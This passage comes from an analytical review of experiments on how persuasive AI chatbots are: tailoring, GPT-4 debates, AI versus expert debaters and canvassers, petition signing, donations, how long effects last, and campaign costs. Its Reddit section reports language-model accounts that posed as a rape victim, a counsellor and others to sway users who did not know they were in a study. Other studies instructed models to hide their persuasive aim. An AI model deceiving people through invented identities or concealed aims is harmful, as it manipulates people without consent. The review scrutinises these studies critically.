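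In one study, 192 people divided 100 points among five climate speeches based on how persuasive they found each one. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the speech that appealed to that value, but there was no such pattern for the speeches about care and purity. In a stricter version, each of 320 people read only one speech, about either loyalty or fairness. They rated it more effective when it matched their political ideology, but a match did not significantly increase the amount they said they would donate.

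Simchon and colleagues focused on openness to experience, the tendency to seek out new things. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real British political advertisements for people high or low in openness, and about 800 people rated each model's versions from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. Each additional standard deviation of mismatch between reader and advertisement lowered the rating by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 points for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result could be due to chance.

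Simchon and colleagues call these effects small but argue that they add up. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 readers, enough to decide a close election. But the simulation counts readers as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement crosses the middle of the scale, not when their opinion changes. Simchon and colleagues defend such ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but at that level the ratings can still differ considerably from either.

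Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers on the personality studies, replied to Hackenburg and Margetts that using simple demographic facts was bound to give a weak result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answer that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain this information. They also point out that their experiment measured changes in opinion. Both sides agree that the experiment did not rule out a benefit from richer data or better methods.

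### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the most quoted evidence for tailoring. Each of its 900 American participants had a structured debate of about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant, arguing a randomly assigned side of a subject such as school uniforms. In some debates of each kind, GPT-4 or the human debater received their opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

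The researchers measured how much each participant agreed with the opponent's side afterwards and reported the results as odds. If a share p of people reach a given level of agreement, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2% compared with an ordinary human opponent (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). For example, if 40% of people reached a given level of agreement against a human, about 55% would reach it against GPT-4 with personal data.

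That comparison changes two things at once, because GPT-4 replaces a person and also receives personal data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be chance. Only the result with the data is statistically significant, but the two versions of GPT-4 may not differ significantly from each other. Testing whether the data made a difference requires comparing them directly.

The original article reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal data than without it (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error in *Author Correction* (2026), which changed the P value to 0.07. The odds of persuasion were 48.7% higher with the data, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than ordinary participants in a timed debate, but it no longer establishes that the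 data helped.

### How the results fit together

The *Levers* experiments give the most precise estimate of how much personal information adds to a conversation's persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, fine-tuning models on conversations that came with such information and nine further personal facts, and giving all of it to the reward model that chose the replies. Across the three methods, personal information added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

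| Study | Tailored to | Compared with | Result for tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | one to nine personal facts | generic message | 1.4 points worse; could be chance |
| Matz and colleagues, single climate speech | political ideology | speech suited to other readers | better ratings, no clear rise in donations |
| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT | openness | advertisement suited to other readers | slightly better ratings |
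| Salvi and colleagues | six personal facts | GPT-4 without the facts | 48.7% better odds; could be chance |
| *Levers* experiments | opinions, reasons and personal facts | model without the information | 0.43 points better |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the comparison groups. The climate speeches and political advertisements were compared with messages meant for somebody else, which is an easier test than comparison with a good generic message. In the NATO results, the tailored message beat the wrongly tailored one by almost 5 points but lost to the generic one by almost 3, so tailoring would have appeared to work if the generic message had been left out.

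Sample size explains more of it. Working back from the P value that Hackenburg and Margetts published, their interval runs from about 3.6 points worse than generic to 0.8 points better, so it includes the *Levers* estimate. An experiment needs roughly this many people in each group to detect a difference reliably:

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

where d is the difference and s is the typical spread of the answers, after allowing for people's initial opinions. If s is 15 points, detecting a difference of 0.43 takes about 19,500 people in each group. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 debates for each version of GPT-4. An experiment that small will usually miss a small benefit, and when it does find one, it will tend to exaggerate it.

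Personal data may also add less in a conversation. If a participant writes that executions comfort victims' families, the model can answer that objection without a profile. This could partly explain the small gain from tailoring in the *Levers* experiments, but not why tailoring failed in the fixed messages of Hackenburg and Margetts or of Argyle and colleagues.

The election experiments give another reason to test personalisation with a randomised comparison. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a post hoc analysis had identified personalisation as the chatbots' most effective strategy. But when Lin and colleagues randomly assigned some people in Poland to a chatbot that did not personalise, its effect on their choice of candidate did not differ significantly from that of the personalised version. Personalisation did seem to help the model arguing for Trzaskowski make his existing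 supporters more likely to vote, but it did not seem to help the model arguing for Nawrocki do the same with his.

The best current estimate is that tailoring arguments to the reader produces a small but real gain in persuasion, about 5% of the effect of a conversation. Richer psychological data might add more, but testing this would take a large experiment that compares tailored messages with a generic one and measures readers' opinions afterward.

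### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested tailored arguments on people who did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers ran accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that language models had written them.

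Some of the comments included invented life stories. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For the tailored comments, a second model guessed the reader's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Other comments were generic, or came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

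In the researchers' draft, 18% of the tailored comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of those from the fine-tuned model and about 3% of comments by ordinary users.

The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers had told the models that the users had given informed consent. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, many users were furious, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the study would have been impossible if users had known about it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

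The persuasion rates are weak evidence. They come from an unpublished draft, and outsiders cannot check the data. The 3% rate for ordinary users isn't a proper control because it includes short remarks that were never serious attempts to persuade. A delta shows that someone publicly conceded a point, but not how far their opinion moved, and people on this forum have asked for counter-arguments. Because the model invented biographies, some readers may have been persuaded by a supposed survivor's testimony rather than by the argument. Even at face value, the rates show almost no benefit from tailoring, at 18% with it and 17% without.

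### Who is easier to move

A campaign that gains little from rewriting its message might gain more by finding the people most open to it. Who they are depends on whether the campaign wants to change preferences or raise turnout. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, opponents of the model's candidate changed their preference most, while supporters became more willing to vote. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting was about 2 points higher after talking with a model that promoted their candidate than after talking with one that promoted the opponent. The difference was 4 to 5 points among supporters who weren't already certain to vote.

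Age may also affect how well tailoring works. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages moved people aged 46 or over significantly more than younger people. They found no such differences by gender, education, party, religion or political engagement. With that many comparisons, one significant difference could appear by chance, so the age result needs to be replicated.

The longest study of individual susceptibility is Talk2AI, which Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. In spring 2025, 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation they rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

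Most people's convictions changed little. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of reported change. Agreeable and extraverted people also reported more change, as did people who enjoy thinking hard.

The word "only" in the title overstates the evidence. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much the models changed anyone's mind. People who trust chatbots may also be more willing to *say* that one influenced them. Carrillo and colleagues themselves interpret the answers as a sense of having been influenced, not as a direct measure of lasting change.

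Experimental evidence does support the role of trust, however. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and found that portraying the model as politically biased made it less persuasive.

A campaign would struggle to pick out susceptible people from a profile like the one in Talk2AI. In one analysis, personal traits and features of the conversation explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Allowing for each person's general tendency to report more or less change raised the share explained to 55%. People differed consistently, but mostly for reasons the questionnaires didn't measure.

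## Comparison with human experts, effects on behaviour and duration

Researchers had mostly compared language models with volunteers who had no training in persuasion and little reason to try hard. A model that persuades better than these volunteers could still do worse than a professional persuader. A change in questionnaire answers also doesn't show whether people will act on their new opinion or still hold it a few months later.

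### Paid lay people in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for succeeding. (An earlier version of the paper listed Philipp Schoenegger first, and later work sometimes cites it under that name.) In the study, 708 people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either the model or another participant. Each question had two possible answers, and a computer chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right one or the wrong one. Quiz takers were paid for correct answers.

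Quiz takers agreed with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Someone who ignored the persuader would agree about half the time, because the persuader argued for the right answer on about half of the questions. Compared with that 50% baseline, Claude raised agreement by about 17.5 percentage points and the humans by about 10. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

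| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude was better than the humans at both helping and misleading quiz takers.

Claude's lead began at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to believe Claude when it argued for a wrong answer. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no such difference. In a quiz, people can sometimes know that an answer is wrong, but a conversation about whether the death penalty is just may never reach a point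 that either side can check.

A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, whose overall lead over humans could have been due to chance. It outperformed them only when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

The human persuaders may have been a weak benchmark, even with a bonus. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. *This House Debates AI* tested an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, against stronger opponents: 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates. The model won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth among the 21 competitors. However, the raters judged who had debated better, and a debater can do that without changing anyone's mind.

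### Champions, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) both tested AI against strong human opponents and measured opinion change. They published the study in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, and later added a follow-up survey and retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its four preregistered experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain.

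The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy issues. Participants typed messages to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the persuader was a person or a machine. The machines included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to use many facts, the approach that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments.

The researchers recruited four kinds of human persuader:

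- **Random lay people** were ordinary survey participants.
- **Tournament winners** came from a three-week elimination contest, in which 1,154 lay people held 9,475 conversations. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth.
- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and eleven were continental champions.
- **Professional canvassers** worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

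The debaters voted for the ten issues on which they expected to be most persuasive, and everybody else had to use the same ones. The best four persuaders in each group won between £250 and £1,000, except among the random lay people, where the top tenth got £10 each. For each conversation, tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus that averaged about £8 and depended on how they did relative to the AI.

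| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
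| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, much more than any human group did. Debaters had nearly twice the effect of random lay people, so selection and preparation clearly helped the humans.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect, because an average could hide a few exceptional persuaders. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4 points below the AI average. The method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which is sensible when each person has held only a couple of dozen conversations but makes exceptional people harder to spot. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, while chance alone would produce about 16 if every persuader were exactly as good as the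 AI.

The AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who began by disagreeing. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue.

### What coaching changed

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to improve by studying the AI, as board-game players have done with programs that beat them. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could argue with the AI, read its instructions and reread their own conversations, with a note of how far each one had shifted the participant's view. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

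After eight hours of coaching, the debaters became more like the AI. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the improvement could be chance. More coaching might achieve more, since eight hours is short compared with the nine years, on average, that they had practised their style of argument.

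### The test of length and speed

Debaters took about 95 seconds per reply and wrote 54 words on average, while the AI replied in less than a second and wrote 294. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a restricted version of the AI that waited about as long as a debater before each reply and wrote about as much.

The waiting time was easy to program, but models don't keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset the requested length every day, so that the average over the whole experiment would come out close to the debaters':

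length to request today = (51 − p × average length so far) ÷ (1 − p)

Here 51 is the target number of words and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the AI had averaged 60 words after 40% of the conversations, the next request would be for (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. The final average was 55 words.

The difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), whereas the unrestricted AI beat the same debaters by 4.1 points. For the same amount of text, the AI was about as persuasive as a very good human who had prepared for weeks. The unrestricted AI won because it could write more than five times as much in each reply.

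The researchers randomly assigned participants to the restricted or unrestricted version, so the restriction caused the loss. Because they changed length and speed together, however, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The wait of a minute and a half before every reply may also have annoyed participants, who rated conversations with the restricted AI 6.4 points lower for enjoyment.

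The chat program also put the humans at some disadvantage. They could not paste text or start typing while they waited for an answer, because the researchers wanted to keep out text written by other AI systems. A campaign worker with prepared paragraphs could reply much faster, though these would not always fit what the voter had just written.

### Claims, confidence and false statements

The restriction also reduced the AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by 7.

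Both results fit the claim-density explanation proposed in *Levers*. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 4 claims to 8 was associated with the same increase in effect as going from 16 to 32. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

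The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the coached debaters' results. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, a 54% increase, so they must have gone from about 3 to about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. If falling from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, the same logarithmic relationship would predict a lead of about 3.5 points over the debaters, but the AI had none. Perhaps the debaters chose their few facts better or answered objections more directly.

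The results also don't show why more claims would make a text more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that suits the reader. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one.

Words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", did not explain the AI's lead in the comparison with experts. The AI used fewer of them than the humans did, and allowing for them did not reduce its lead. In the earlier quiz, Liu and colleagues had found that such words statistically accounted for part of Claude's lead over humans.

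Participants were very poor at recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how far participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as closely associated with opinion change. In the third *Levers* experiment, by contrast, inaccurate claims had almost no association with opinion change. These are correlations, but they give little reason to expect readers to discount false statements in a long and fluent reply. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

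### Writing to strangers

The experts had to work entirely in writing, which probably suited the debaters and canvassers less well than speaking, since a canvasser on a doorstep can see whether the other person is losing patience. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two large studies that weaken this objection. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and the other found that attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared a human expert on video with an AI in text.

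The persuaders were also strangers to the people they wrote to. Much political persuasion happens between people who know each other, and a sister's message about an execution may be more persuasive than a champion debater's. Experienced politicians, salespeople and negotiators might also do better than the groups tested.

### From opinions to signatures

Agreeing with a statement commits a participant to nothing, so in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether 14,779 British adults would sign a real petition after talking with a model. The petitions came from organisations such as Liberty, the Woodland Trust and the Electoral Reform Society, and their demands included changing the voting system, ending facial recognition and allowing asylum seekers to work.

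Each participant first reported how much they supported one petition and the organisation behind it. They then talked with a model for about seven minutes, either about the petition or, in the control group, about a neutral topic such as recycling. The persuading models had instructions not to reveal their aim. Anyone willing to sign afterwards had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails and press a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step and passed the signatures on to the real petition.

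The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, different persuasion strategies and some different petitions, so the larger effect has several possible causes.

Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, people in the treatment group gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus. They also made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that raised money for it, but much of that effect came from a single petition, on child poverty.

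### Why opinions and signatures came apart

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also led to the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

The correlation of 0.18 is not detectably different from zero, but there could still be a strong relationship in either direction. With only eight strategies, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the two measures varies little.

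Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, as in earlier studies, but it had the smallest effect on signing (16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to a pledge raised it by 20.6. A model that could choose freely among all the strategies did best, at 23.7. The fact-based strategy was still successful and trailed the others by only a few points. In the first experiment, instructions to use facts about the issue did about as well on signing as the other instructions.

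In both experiments, groups who reported learning more had changed their opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they were no more likely to sign.

The likely explanation is the distinction political scientists draw between persuasion, which changes what people think, and mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already think. Suppose two people talk with a model about a petition to abolish the death penalty. A supporter of executions moves from 20 to 35 on a scale of agreement with the petition but doesn't sign, because she still disagrees. A lifelong opponent stays at 95 and signs, because nobody had asked him before. Only the first conversation would count as a success in an opinion study, and only the second in a petition study.

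This matches what Hackenburg and colleagues found when they divided participants by their initial views. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. They checked that the change in supporters' opinions was not small merely because their initial ratings were near the top of the scale. The analysis was exploratory, but the pattern is strong enough to matter to campaigns, which may get more signatures by talking with people who already agree than by arguing with those who don't.

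### Votes and turnout

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues only partly support this division. In the United States, the models changed opponents' preferences and made supporters more willing to vote. In Canada, neither candidate's model significantly raised supporters' likelihood of voting. In Poland, Trzaskowski's model raised it by 4.4 points, but Nawrocki's did not. Many people had already said they were 100% certain to vote, so their answers could not go any higher.

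Stated vote choice, which depends on both preference and willingness to vote, moved more consistently. Canadians who talked with the model arguing for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked with the model arguing for Pierre Poilievre, and the corresponding figure for Poilievre was 9.8. The two figures were 9.5 and 6.3 in Poland, and 3.1 and 2.2 in the United States. Each figure compares two groups that heard opposing arguments, so it includes the effects of both models and would be smaller if measured against a group that heard neither.

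The share of Canadians who said they would vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after they talked with a model arguing for him, but by only 2.5 points when the model was forbidden to use facts. A stated vote may behave more like an opinion than a signature, since participants only have to tick a box. The researchers in these experiments did not check how participants actually voted.

### Raising money against professional canvassers

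In the fourth experiment of their comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers at the canvassers' usual work, raising money for charity. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

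People who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group. People who had talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more, about three times the effect. The difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1) was very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

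Claude used facts about what a donation achieves in practice, as its instructions required. A fact of this kind, for example "this amount pays for one treated bed net", tells readers what their own money would do. The kind that had collected the fewest signatures was facts about the issue itself, for example "malaria kills many children".

Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, and also found it more empathetic. Since Claude scored higher on everything, the ratings may only reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so they don't show which technique worked.

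The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win the same large prizes as the debaters, but they got no bonus for each conversation and had to type. The result shows that Claude was much better than they were at raising small sums by text message from people in a paid survey, but not that it would beat them in the street.

The small sums also limit what the experiment can show. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's salary, just as signing a petition is easier than getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. Participants in both behavioural studies were also paid to take part, so the studies do not establish whether people would hold such conversations unpaid.

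### After a few weeks

All the effects described so far were measured within minutes of a conversation. In the first *Levers* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. A nine-minute conversation rarely produces an effect of several points that lasts at all.

Vargiu and Nai report a similar figure for the American election experiment, with roughly one-third of the effect remaining after a month. That figure is less secure than it sounds. Lin and colleagues obtained it by relating each person's lasting change to their immediate change:

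change after a month ≈ b × change immediately after the conversation

Lin and colleagues estimated b at 0.34, meaning that about a third of a person's immediate change was still present later. But people's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Suppose a participant means to answer 70, enters 60 by mistake, and then answers 70 both after the conversation and a month later. The apparent 10-point change has lasted in full, although the conversation had no effect. They also adjusted for each person's first answer, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

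Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly avoids the problem. By this comparison, an estimated 26% of the original effect on candidate preference remained, but this was not significantly different from zero. Lin and colleagues argue that such a comparison is too imprecise to detect a small remaining effect, and their simulations support this. The American data are therefore compatible with a third of the effect lasting and also with none. One outcome did differ significantly after a month: people who had talked with the model arguing for Harris were 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked with the model arguing for Trump. This may be chance, because the researchers tested several outcomes and there was no such difference for votes for Trump.

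*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement were still present after two weeks. This is weak evidence by itself, because the study had only about 50 participants and the two-week result was barely significant (P = 0.043) after the researchers had removed two outliers.

### After five to ten months

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with experts. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone from the first three experiments to rate the same policy statements again, and 2,782 people did.

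| | Immediately afterwards | After five to ten months |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (interval −1.1 to 1.9) |

At the follow-up, about 14% of the AI's effect remained. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and the AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they used the same questions and statistical models as in the original experiments. People who had talked with an AI were as likely to respond to the follow-up as those who had talked with a human.

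Few people would still be trying to please the researchers ten months later, so at least the remaining 1.9 points probably reflect a real change of mind. The other 11 points are harder to interpret, because some people may have forgotten the arguments or heard better ones since, and some may never have believed what they reported at the end of the conversation.

Together, the follow-ups suggest that most of the loss comes early. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but about 14% remained. The follow-ups covered different models and issues, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of the curve.

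About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 and let them choose again how much to donate. Neither the people who had talked with Claude nor those who had talked with a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. The lack of a detectable lasting effect matters less to a charity than it would to a political party, because the charity keeps the first donation whatever the donor thinks later.

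A party needs the change in opinion to last until polling day. By these figures, a single conversation in the spring would have an effect of about 2 points at an autumn election, and one in the last week of the campaign would have an effect several times as large. Repeated conversations over the summer might keep the effect from fading, but none of these follow-ups tested that.

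## Cost, reach and the assistants people already use

The AI systems that beat championship debaters moved opinion by 12.9 points, but only among people who received a fee for taking part. A campaign has to find people who will talk to a chatbot for nothing, and most of those it contacts will ignore it. A simple model of its influence on a whole population is

average influence = share who engage × effect per person × part that lasts

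The share who engage is the fraction of contacted people who have the conversation. The part that lasts is the fraction of the effect that remains on the day that matters, such as polling day.

Suppose a campaign against the death penalty sends every adult in a city a link to its chatbot, and 2% of them talk with it. In the comparison with experts, opinion moved by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained after five to ten months. With the same effects, average opinion in the city would move by 0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26 points on the 0–100 scale right after the conversations, and 0.02 × 1.9 = 0.04 points would remain by an election later in the year. The table shows other rates of engagement.

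| Share who engage | Average influence immediately | After five to ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 0.002 points |
| 1% | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
| 2% | 0.26 points | 0.04 points |
| 10% | 1.29 points | 0.19 points |
| 50% | 6.45 points | 0.95 points |

The model assumes that people who follow a link to a political chatbot respond to it as paid participants do, which may be wrong. If most people who follow the link already oppose the death penalty, the chatbot can't shift their opinions much further, although the campaign might get signatures or donations from them.

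It also assumes that every conversation adds to what people would otherwise have heard. The chatbot adds less persuasion for a voter who would otherwise have watched the campaign's video than for one who would have watched football. Hackenburg and colleagues identify this as a research gap because nobody has measured how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion. If the other side also runs a chatbot, the two effects partly cancel. With equally persuasive chatbots and engagement of 2% and 1.5%, the net movement would be 0.06 points.

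The experiments cannot measure the engagement rate. In the *Levers* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues write that people may not be willing to hold long political conversations outside a survey, and they describe this as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) write that most studies also leave out whether people regard such contact from a campaign as legitimate.

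### What one persuaded voter costs

For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments and then tried to recruit people. The experiments preceded the larger ones that Chen, Kalla and Le ran on newer models. In the first of the two, 5,198 Americans talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college fees for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements and again found no advantage for the chatbot.

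The researchers then recruited people for conversations in three ways. They ran advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They ran a second set offering $1 for a conversation. For the third method, they used the price of a participant on the survey site Prolific. To compare these with ordinary campaigning, they estimated the cost of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. In each case,

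cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact ÷ share of contacts persuaded

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 per view | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 per conversation | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 per conversation | 5 percentage points | $53 |
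| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 per conversation | 5 percentage points | $48 |

By these figures the chatbot is cheaper, but that depends on an assumption about how much of each effect survives outside the survey. The video and the chatbot both had a 5-point effect in the survey, yet the advertisement's effect in the table is one hundred times smaller. Chen and colleagues reasoned that survey participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, while people waiting for a YouTube clip may look away. They asked twelve academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive in practice. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used 1%, because campaign advertising often has very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would survive.

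With the median answer of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The same 14% would raise the chatbot's cost to between $340 and $530. Any discount applied equally to both leaves advertising 48 to 74 times cheaper.

It is reasonable to assume that the chatbot keeps more of its survey effect than the advertisement does, since someone who types a reply is paying attention. But if the advertisement keeps 1%, the chatbot has to keep between 48% and 74% to match the $100. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. In the conversations they read, the people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people from Meta.

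The price of the advertisement is just as uncertain. Campaign professionals put it at $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election season, while Google's data suggested $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices and with the harsh 1% assumption, persuading one voter would cost $5 to $16. The calculation favours the advertisement in one way, because it combines the assumed effect of a three-minute video with the price of ordinary advertising slots.

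A "persuaded voter" here is someone who agrees with a policy on college fees five weeks later, which is very different from changing a vote. The chatbots were also older models. In the later experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer ones immediately raised support for the same policy by 20.3 points. If the same fraction of that effect lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third.

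Cheaper computing would save much less, because running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all of the remaining $3.63 was spent on getting someone to start one. Even with the $1 payment, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement wrote at least two messages. That 0.9% engagement rate is less than half the 2% assumed in the worked example.

Prolific's size also limits how many people could be persuaded. It has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading one in twenty would mean persuading 5,500 people. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. The Meta estimate extrapolates from a test on 8,253 people to an audience about 16,000 times larger,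 and the researchers suspect that a university's name on the advertisement attracted people who would have ignored a campaign.

### Why reach may matter more than skill

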